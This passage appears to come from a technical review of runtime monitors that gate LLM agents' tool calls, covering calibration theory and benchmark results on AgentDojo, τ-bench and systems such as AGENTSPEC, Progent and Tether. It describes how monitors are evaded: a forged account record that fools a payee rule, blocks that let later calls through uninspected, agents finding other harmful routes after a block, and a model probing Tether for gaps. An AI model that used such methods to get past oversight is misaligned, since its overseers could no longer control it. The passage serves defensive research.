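Theorem 1 also covers a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, but only if the gate has a reliable way to identify personal data. In practice, the gate relies on a judge's risk score, so it can miss violations and block compliant actions. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false blocks but increases misses.

Ray uses a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible trade-off between false blocks and misses. The gate compares how likely the evidence would be if the action were a violation with how likely it would be if the action complied. Blocking the actions with the highest ratios gives the fewest false blocks for any permitted rate of misses. No prompt or combination of judges can do better with the same information. More information, such as the source of an instruction, can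 improve the best achievable trade-off, but a particular judge may not use it well.

The trade-off also depends on which violations occur. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 15% of the violations in Ray's hand-made set of tool calls and blocked 9% of the compliant actions. On AgentDojo, it missed 46% of the attack goals and blocked 10% of the compliant tasks. A developer therefore cannot rely on an error rate measured on another firm's violations.

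### A certificate that blocks everything

A developer can set the threshold from examples without knowing how the judge's scores are distributed. The method is called conformal calibration. The developer collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If an agent takes H steps and the developer accepts a probability δ of an unsafe run, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

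k = ⌊ (n + 1) · δ / H ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. A new violation of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The gate misses it only if it scores below the k-th lowest known violation, which happens with probability at most k / (n + 1), and this is no more than δ/H. Over H steps, the probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most δ.

The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, though a poor judge wrongly blocks more actions. It holds on average over possible sets of examples, and the earlier caveat about attackers who alter what the judge reads still applies.

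If k is zero, there is no score below which the gate can safely allow an action, so it blocks everything. At a target of 5%, this happened with all 23 judges that Ray tested. The AgentDojo data contained 35 violations, and Ray used about half of them to set the threshold and the rest to test it. With 18 violations and a single step, k is 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, rounded down to zero. This calculation doesn't use the judge's scores, so the gate would have blocked everything even with a perfect judge.

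For a single step, 19 violations would have been enough to set a threshold, because k is 20 × 0.05 = 1. For a run of ten steps, the developer would need at least 199 violations. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor H, but it requires complete runs that resemble future ones.

Having enough examples to set a threshold does not guarantee a useful gate. At a target miss rate of 10%, k is 1, so the lowest-scoring known violation sets the threshold. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78.0% of compliant tasks. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the test could not confirm that the gate met the target.

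### Why recordings without a gate are not enough

These error rates assume the agent's proposals are fixed, but an agent whose call has failed usually tries something else. Ray gives an example with two systems that each propose up to two actions. In both systems, the first action is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, one system always proposes a harmless action next, but the other proposes a violation half the time.

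To rule out any violation, the gate has to block the first action in both systems, so it blocks an average of half a compliant action per run. In the system that may try again, the gate also has to block the second action, which raises the average to one. Recordings of the two systems running without a gate would look identical, so a developer could not use them to predict how many compliant actions the gate would block.

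A gate can therefore benefit from keeping a record of what it has blocked. In another of Ray's examples, a blocked agent always tries again, and the second attempt always gets the same low risk score. That attempt is a violation with probability 0.60 if the first action had a high score, and 0.02 if it had a low one. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, the best gate that stores the first score blocks 0.55 compliant actions per run. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

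### The test on 949 episodes

Ray then placed a gate inside a running agent, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model now well behind current systems. The tasks came from the four parts of AgentDojo. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored each proposed call, and the gate blocked any call that scored 0.5 or higher.

| Tasks | Episodes | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Calls blocked | Task success, without and with the gate |
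|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12, 0 | 91% | 0.382, 0.375 |
| Slack | 105 | 25, 3 | 60% | 0.219, 0.162 |
| Travel | 140 | 8, 1 | 62% | 0.107, 0.064 |
| Workspace | 560 | 0, 0 | 85% | 0.264, 0.163 |
| All | 949 | 45, 4 | 78% | 0.254, 0.180 |

The gate prevented most attacks, but largely by blocking most calls. It also reduced completed tasks from 241 to 171. Of the 70 lost tasks, 57 were in the workspace group, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. In banking, the gate blocked 91% of calls, yet task success barely changed. The share of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of lost work, perhaps because an agent that keeps repeating a blocked call raises that share without losing another task.

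A lighter gate let agents complete more tasks but offered little protection. With a 7-billion-parameter judge and a threshold of 0.7, it blocked 12% of calls and kept task success at 0.243. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, but the drop was not statistically significant across the groups. Gemma-2-9B did no better in a further test. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9.

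Some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. Ray reran the 389 episodes outside the workspace group and compared each one with and without a gate. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it.

Some attacks succeeded only with a gate in place, and Ray takes them as proof that blocking one action can lead the agent into a different attack. This is plausible but not proven, because ordinary variation between runs could account for the five attacks with the stricter gate. Without any gate, the same 389 episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the main test and 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed for a reason other than a gate.

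### What happens after a block

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested AttriGuard, a defence that checks whether an agent would still propose a tool call if outside text had less influence, and tracked what agents did after individual calls were blocked. On tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it.

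AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls in these runs, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the user did not get the authorised result in any of them. Ahad and colleagues conclude that a block is "a state transition, not the final outcome". The exact proportions are uncertain because the runs covered only 14 different tasks.

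They also found that, in the version they tested, some blocks caused AttriGuard to let the next batch of calls through without the usual inspection. This affected 18 privileged calls, two of which produced the unauthorised outcome. A gate with this fault fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor, and a test that stopped at the first block would not reveal the fault.

Blocking a tool call can end useful work even when the block is correct. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that 55 of 300 coding runs with its guardrails lost legitimate work, and identifies agents that give up on feasible tasks as the main remaining problem. Results from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, show that much depends on whether the agent can meet a gate's requirements. One of its gates, Policy-Guard, requires steps such as explicit confirmation before certain calls.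 In 1,242 benign episodes, it held 175 authorised calls that later passed and never approved another 147. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed.

Gates can also help agents complete tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that simple checks on arguments and database records can raise task success by stopping the agent from making changes that would make the task impossible to complete. This benefit is most likely where actions are irreversible and the rules are exact.

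### Explaining or repairing a blocked call

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate that checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a proof-checking language. The rules can refer to the current state and to earlier events, such as whether the agent has read an order before changing it. They proved that every call the gate allows satisfies the rules, provided that the gate has correct information about the environment and every consequential call passes through it. A gate that gives reasons for refusing a call makes it easier for the agent to continue.

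The gate also records each approved call before the tool runs. A payment that times out may still have gone through, as in the earlier case of the lost bank confirmation, so the gate uses this record to stop the agent from repeating it.

Sankar and colleagues tested the gate with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. The agents carried out at least 33 rule-breaking calls without the gate and none with it. Average task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run, and 70.9% when the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint. The rules did not cover the whole written policy, and an LLM judge still found a breach in 6.5% of episodes with the gate and hints, compared with 9.7% without the gate.

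Success on legitimate tasks fell much more in a second test, in which the agent had permission to read records but not to change anything. It dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%, while the success rate of direct injection attacks dropped from 57.9% to 5.9%. Most of the loss on legitimate tasks came from the restricted permissions rather than from gate errors. Legitimate success stayed the same on the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

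The researchers also developed a way to repair a blocked call, which corresponds to substitution in Ray's theory. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70 more, the software can suggest 40 instead and prove that the rules allow it. On recorded refusals, it found a permitted change for 88 of the 252 calls with unacceptable argument values, in a median time of two milliseconds. The running gate does not use these repairs yet.

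Ray proves that substitution does not let a gate enforce any additional rules, although it can reduce the burden of enforcement. A repaired payment can satisfy the limit and still be wrong. If the assistant has to pay a supplier €200 and only €100 of the day's limit remains, sending €100 may breach the contract. Sankar and colleagues therefore require each repair to meet a separate condition that specifies which changes preserve the user's intent. The developer has to write that condition, and if it is wrong, the proof does not guarantee that repairs preserve the user's intent.

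## Checking proposed calls versus checking observed effects

If "drafts/march.docx" is a link to a signed contract, as in the earlier example, a monitor that checks only the tool call will let the office assistant overwrite the contract. A monitor that watches the file system could detect that the contract was about to change. Checking calls is simpler and works for almost any tool. Checking effects requires a way to carry out an action provisionally, which is possible for a file but usually not for a bank transfer.

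### Rules attached to tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, developed a small language for rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger (an event such as an attempted tool call), a check made up of predicates (yes-or-no tests), and a response. Their introductory example concerns an agent that transfers money for its user:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
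check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family. In symbols, a rule is a triple (η, P, E) of a trigger, a set of predicates and a list of responses. When η occurs, the rule applies if

p(u, τ) = true for every p in P

where u is the user's request and τ is the run so far. Because τ contains earlier actions, a predicate could also add up the day's payments. AgentSpec can respond by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out an action that the developer chose in advance, or telling the LLM that its plan breaks a rule so that it proposes another. The last response depends on the model's judgement, so it offers the weakest protection.

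In one test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. Hand-written rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs the rules did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. In tests with a robot, the rules eliminated hazardous outcomes in ten categories of task, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios built around violations. Evaluating the rules' predicates took at most about three milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run of the coding agent.

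Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results are better evidence of what the language can express than of how well it handles unforeseen risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the cases and tested those rules on the rest, where they caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some rules failed because they listed only the sensitive files in the examples.

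*Progent* (2025) applies the principle of least privilege, which means allowing only the calls a task needs. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the arguments. For example, the office assistant's policy might allow payments of up to €200 to listed suppliers and forbid all deletions. A rule can also name a fallback action for a blocked call. The rule language is based on JSON Schema, a standard way to declare what a JSON object may contain. The developer either wraps each tool in Progent's check or routes traffic between the agent and the model through a proxy.

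Progent can use an LLM to write a policy for each request and revise it after a tool returns a result. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), hostile text in a tool result may cause the LLM to loosen the policy. If developers write the policy by hand, the guarantee depends on the policy being correct and complete. Progent includes a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions, but neither can determine whether €200 is the right limit. Progent is one of a group of defences that enforce rules outside the model, and several of them have almost eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo. However, their developers tested them on fixed sets of attacks, and an attacker who knows the rules can look for a harmful call that the rules allow.

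### What a call is supposed to mean

Both systems rely on a semantic contract, the assumption that the actions a monitor checks match what happens. A rule about the payment tool works if that tool pays the named payee the named amount and nothing else the agent can call moves money. This assumption is reasonable for a narrow tool whose code the developer controls.

Relying on the proposed call is much less reasonable for a tool that runs programs. One AgentSpec rule is meant to stop a coding agent from printing material from untrusted websites. Its predicates search the program's source text for a web address outside an approved list and for a statement that writes output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that analysing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Even that analysis could not always predict what a program will do with data it receives only while running.

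Enforcing a rule about past events also requires an accurate record of them. The office assistant's monitor cannot enforce "no deletion without approval" unless the harness records approvals in a form that no one can fake by putting text in an invoice.

### Temporal rules on recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such rules on recorded runs, without running any agents. They wrote the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data, to earlier events and to elapsed time. One rule requires approval before any destructive action:

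□ ∀a. ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )

Here □ means "at every step" and ♦ means "now or at some earlier step". Four similar rules cover disabling protections, committing money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The table shows how often at least one of the five rules triggered an alarm. The AgentDojo runs came from GPT-4o. STAC is a collection of attacks that combine calls that each look harmless on their own.

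| Recorded runs | Number | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,931 | 70.1% |
| Attack chains in STAC | 483 | 71.8% |
| Benign runs in AgentDojo | 123 | 29.3% |

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% on benign runs is far too high for a monitor that blocks actions, but it is largely due to the benchmark. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, so the user has no later chance to approve anything. The condition approved(a) was therefore never true, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type, just as a list of forbidden verbs would have. On the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, because both involve payments. τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, includes a simulated customer who can approve actions. In 52.5% of the 1,980 τ-bench runs examined, the customer gave explicit permission before the agent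 changed anything, so the same rules could have distinguished approved actions from unapproved ones.

Rules that use more of the recorded data did better. One such rule flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in the user's account records. It raised alarms on 6 of 25 benign banking runs, compared with 11 for a rule that flags every financial action, but it detected 70.0% of successful attacks rather than 79.2%.

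An attacker can forge the history that this rule depends on. In 94.0% of 403 flagged runs, one planted line formatted as an account record made the monitor treat the attacker's account as familiar. Kekatos and colleagues repaired the rule by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent itself had requested. The repair stopped every forgery they tried without changing the detection rate or the number of false alarms. The original and repaired rules gave identical results on runs without forged records, so only a test with an attacker could reveal the weakness.

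Four monitoring programs, including one with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so proving the monitor correct would not have helped. The proof did not cover the software that translated tool names into logical events. That software at first treated any name containing "ack" as an approval, including those of unrelated Slack tools, until the researchers found and fixed the error.

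### Gates that read the current records

The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* also apply to tool calls, but they consult the database before deciding. The paper uses airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If the agent cancels an ineligible booking, the tool reports success. Of the failures by GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, 78% were silent in this way.

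Four gates enforced written policies by checking whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether baggage charges were correct, whether the number of passengers would change, and whether the agent had read a record before altering it. When a gate rejected a call, it returned a reason, and the agent could try something else.

| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
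| GPT-4o mini, repeated with 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks solved in all five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. Reading the database was particularly useful in a task where the user lies to get a cancellation, because a false claim in the conversation does not change the booking record. The agents solved this task in 16 of 16 runs with gates, compared with at most 1 of 16 without.

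The gain depends on the tools. In the retail tasks, the tools already block most forbidden requests, and adding gates changed success from 62.5% to 57.8%, which is within the margin of error. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench with a much worse outcome. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than one task in twenty safely and correctly, even though 94% of their unsafe actions were stopped, because they found other harmful ways to proceed. The results may differ because blocking an action doesn't always leave the agent with an acceptable plan. Blocking a wrongful cancellation can keep an airline task from failing, since that change alone would make it fail. If the agent has no acceptable plan, a block removes only one of its bad options.

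These gates also let a call through if they crash. That is defensible when the goal is to improve customer service, but a gate meant to stop attackers should block the call.

### Running the command before deciding

The monitor in *Tether* lets a command run and then decides whether its effects may last. It works as follows:

1. It starts the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary folder.
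2. It records the command's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, write data or contact another computer.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request until the monitor has checked the actions so far.
4. Software called Isolate translates the record into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including read, write, copy, delete and upload.
5. A monitor written in Lean checks these actions against the policy and keeps track of which files contain sensitive data.
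6. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether checks the effects a command produces when the shell runs it, so it never has to predict how the shell will interpret the command. ShellPlan avoids wrong predictions by accepting only a strict subset of shell commands, whereas Tether can also handle a Python script whose behaviour is not apparent from the command.

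### The same upload, allowed and then denied

The paper's main example involves an inventory of a company's servers, which must not leave the company, and a status report, which the agent may upload to GitHub. Tether gives every file f a label σ(f). In the example the labels are Public and Sensitive, and Sensitive is the stricter. The policy permits an upload of f only if σ(f) is Public. Copying file s over file d changes the label of d to

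σ′(d) = σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)

where loc(d) is a label attached to the destination folder, here Public, and ⊔ selects the stricter of the two labels. The agent then runs three commands.

| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report before | Verdict | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
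| Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that considers only the current call has to treat them the same way. A rule that searches a log of past commands could find the copy, but it would also have to recognise copies that pass through intermediate files. With m kinds of copying action, there are m^j possible chains of j steps. Covering every chain of up to k steps therefore takes

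m + m² + … + m^k

patterns, which is 120 for three kinds of action and four steps. A chain of five steps would still escape. With labels, one rule covers chains of any length because each copy passes the label on.

Tether also labels the agent's context, which is everything the model has read. If a command prints a sensitive file to the model, Tether labels the context sensitive, along with anything the agent then writes from it. Copying the file directly doesn't change the context's label because the model never reads the contents. An agent can therefore copy a sensitive file and still upload a public one.

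### What Lean proves and what only tests can show

Some of the theorems are about the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule can never override a denial, and a denied action never changes a label. Others establish seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in the experiments, including the one mentioned earlier about keeping secret data out of the agent's context.

For these theorems to protect real files, Isolate has to report the right abstract actions, and this is Tether's semantic contract. Let F(c) be the movements of data that occur when command c runs, and G(c) the movements that Isolate infers. The contract requires

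F(c) ⊆ G(c)

G(c) doesn't have to match the actual data movements exactly, because an extra movement makes labels stricter and can cause only a needless denial. Isolate is designed to infer extra movements. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Isolate infers that data passed between them, even if what the script wrote was unrelated to the first file.

Errors in the other direction are dangerous. Copying a public file over a sensitive one correctly replaces the sensitive label, because the old contents are gone, but appending the public file must preserve that label. If Isolate mistook an append for a copy, it would mark sensitive data as public, and the policy would then allow the data to be uploaded without violating any theorem.

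The researchers looked for such errors with fuzzing, running a program on many randomly generated inputs. For each test, the fuzzer generated a random sequence of abstract file operations, from which the correct labels and verdict follow directly. It then turned every operation into a randomly chosen real mechanism, such as a chain of shell programs or a transfer inside the operating system. Isolate observed the resulting script, and the researchers compared its labels and verdict with the correct ones.

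They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed the gaps it had exposed. One gap involved hard links, which give a file a second name. Both kinds of test can reveal errors in Isolate, but neither can show that none remain. The guarantee also holds only if the operating system, the tracing software and the proxy are sound, which the proofs assume.

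### Results inside and outside the scope

The researchers compared Tether with auto mode, an LLM judge that reviews commands in Claude Code, by replaying recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, two benchmarks of coding and administration tasks. Auto mode used Claude Sonnet 5 in this comparison.

| Monitor | Attacks caught, out of 344 | Benign runs with a false alarm, out of 1,590 |
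|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether's false-positive rate was 2.3% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena. Of its 74 false alarms, 50 were for unrequested edits to protected files, 7 were for contact with undeclared hosts, and 17 were for reads of confidential files, for instance by a search that opens every file in a folder. Tether cannot detect whether such a search used the contents, so it treats the agent as having read them.

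The policy may perform worse on new tasks. The researchers repeatedly used an LLM to revise it and checked each version against benchmark runs, so the false-positive rates partly reflect that tuning. The runs were also recordings, which cannot show how an agent would respond to a denial.

The 100% figure covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. A separate analysis covered other runs that could be replayed. Of these, 28.2% on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena required judging content, such as whether a file the agent was allowed to edit contained malicious code, which no rule about files and network connections can do. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, used background processes or databases, whose internal activity Tether does not follow. A stricter policy can block these, but it would also stop legitimate work that needs a database.

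Another limitation is that Tether can read the contents of encrypted requests only for the simulated sites in its tests, so using it on the open internet would require a proxy that decrypts traffic.

### What staging can hold back

A monitor can seldom hold back an agent's actions as an edit automaton does, because the agent needs their results. A disposable layer solves this problem for local files by letting a command read back its own changes as if they were permanent while the monitor still holds them back.

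Suppose the firm requires a log entry after every change to a contract. A gate of the kind in Ray's theorems has to decide on the change before the entry exists. A monitor with a disposable layer can let a script change the contract and write the entry, then apply both or discard both. Tether's policies do not use this ability, because they express only safety properties. Tether also applies or discards changes at the end of each command, so it cannot wait for a log entry that the agent writes with its next command. Keeping the layer open longer would allow that, but colleagues would not see the agent's changes in the meantime, and their edits might conflict with those changes.

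Network requests are different because a program waiting for a reply cannot continue while the proxy holds its request. Tether therefore has to decide whether to forward each request based on the actions so far, much like a mandatory results automaton. For example, if a command uploads a public report and then tries to change a protected system file, Tether forwards the upload, denies the change and discards the command's file edits, but it cannot retrieve the report.

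For the same reason, Tether could not undo a payment made early in a script that later broke a rule. Holding back actions outside the computer requires help from whoever receives them. An email server might keep messages in an outbox for ten minutes, or a bank might accept cancellations until the end of the day. The office assistant's monitor could then withdraw an action after seeing what followed, if it did so before the deadline.

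### Approvals that no longer hold

Holding an action back gives the state more time to change between the check and the effect. For example, after the employee approves an invoice for payment, a colleague may add a note to it or dispute it before the money leaves. Both edits change the record, but only the dispute should stop the payment.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how well different checks tell such changes apart. They implemented 16 operations in a PostgreSQL database, such as publishing data, deleting files and granting access. Between the agent's read and its write, another program made a change that either invalidated the action or left it safe. The study tested three kinds of guard that could allow or block the write.

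| Guard | Blocks the write if | Safe writes blocked after harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Anything in the monitored state has changed | 100% |
| Record version | The record has changed since the agent read it | 80% |
| Predicate | The conditions that make the action safe no longer hold | 0% |

None of the three allowed an unsafe write under the conditions that the operations declared. The database evaluates the guard as part of the write itself, so it applies the action u to the current state s only if P(u, s) is true, where P is the guard's condition. Nothing can alter the record between the test and the write. When the software instead checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, though the researchers had deliberately placed every change between the two steps. With randomly timed changes, the rate was at most 0.2%, but this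 offers little assurance if an attacker can choose when to make the change.

A predicate protects only against the changes its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expires after the agent reads it. The predicate guard missed all five. The version and epoch guards stopped three, because those hazards altered the record itself. The other two, including a new reference to a file the agent was deleting, changed data elsewhere. Even after the researchers added a test for references, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials when another program was adding a reference at the same moment. These deletions stopped only after the researchers made both programs lock the same record before acting.

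Approvals are often stored in a different system from the data. In one setup, the software checked authorisation with a separate service and then made an otherwise guarded write, and 9.1% of writes were unsafe because permission had been withdrawn between the check and the write. The office assistant would have this problem if the employee approved payments in a chat program that the bank never checked. The researchers suggest attaching the decision to the write, for example as a token that the receiving system checks.

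A version guard also needs to get the version number from the harness rather than from the LLM. When the guard used the number that the LLM had written in its call, 4.9% of writes were unsafe. Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. If that number happened to match the record's new version, the guard let the outdated action through. When the harness supplied the number it had recorded during the read, no writes were unsafe.

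Tether has a similar gap between when a command reads a file and when its changes take effect. Before applying the changes, a developer could check whether the file's version has changed since the command read it, but this would also discard some work when the edits to the file were harmless.

The information an agent receives after a block affects what it does next. Four small models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and given a possibly outdated copy of the record. This fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. The guard would have blocked those attempts too, so the more specific message mainly keeps the agent from repeating a call that cannot succeed.
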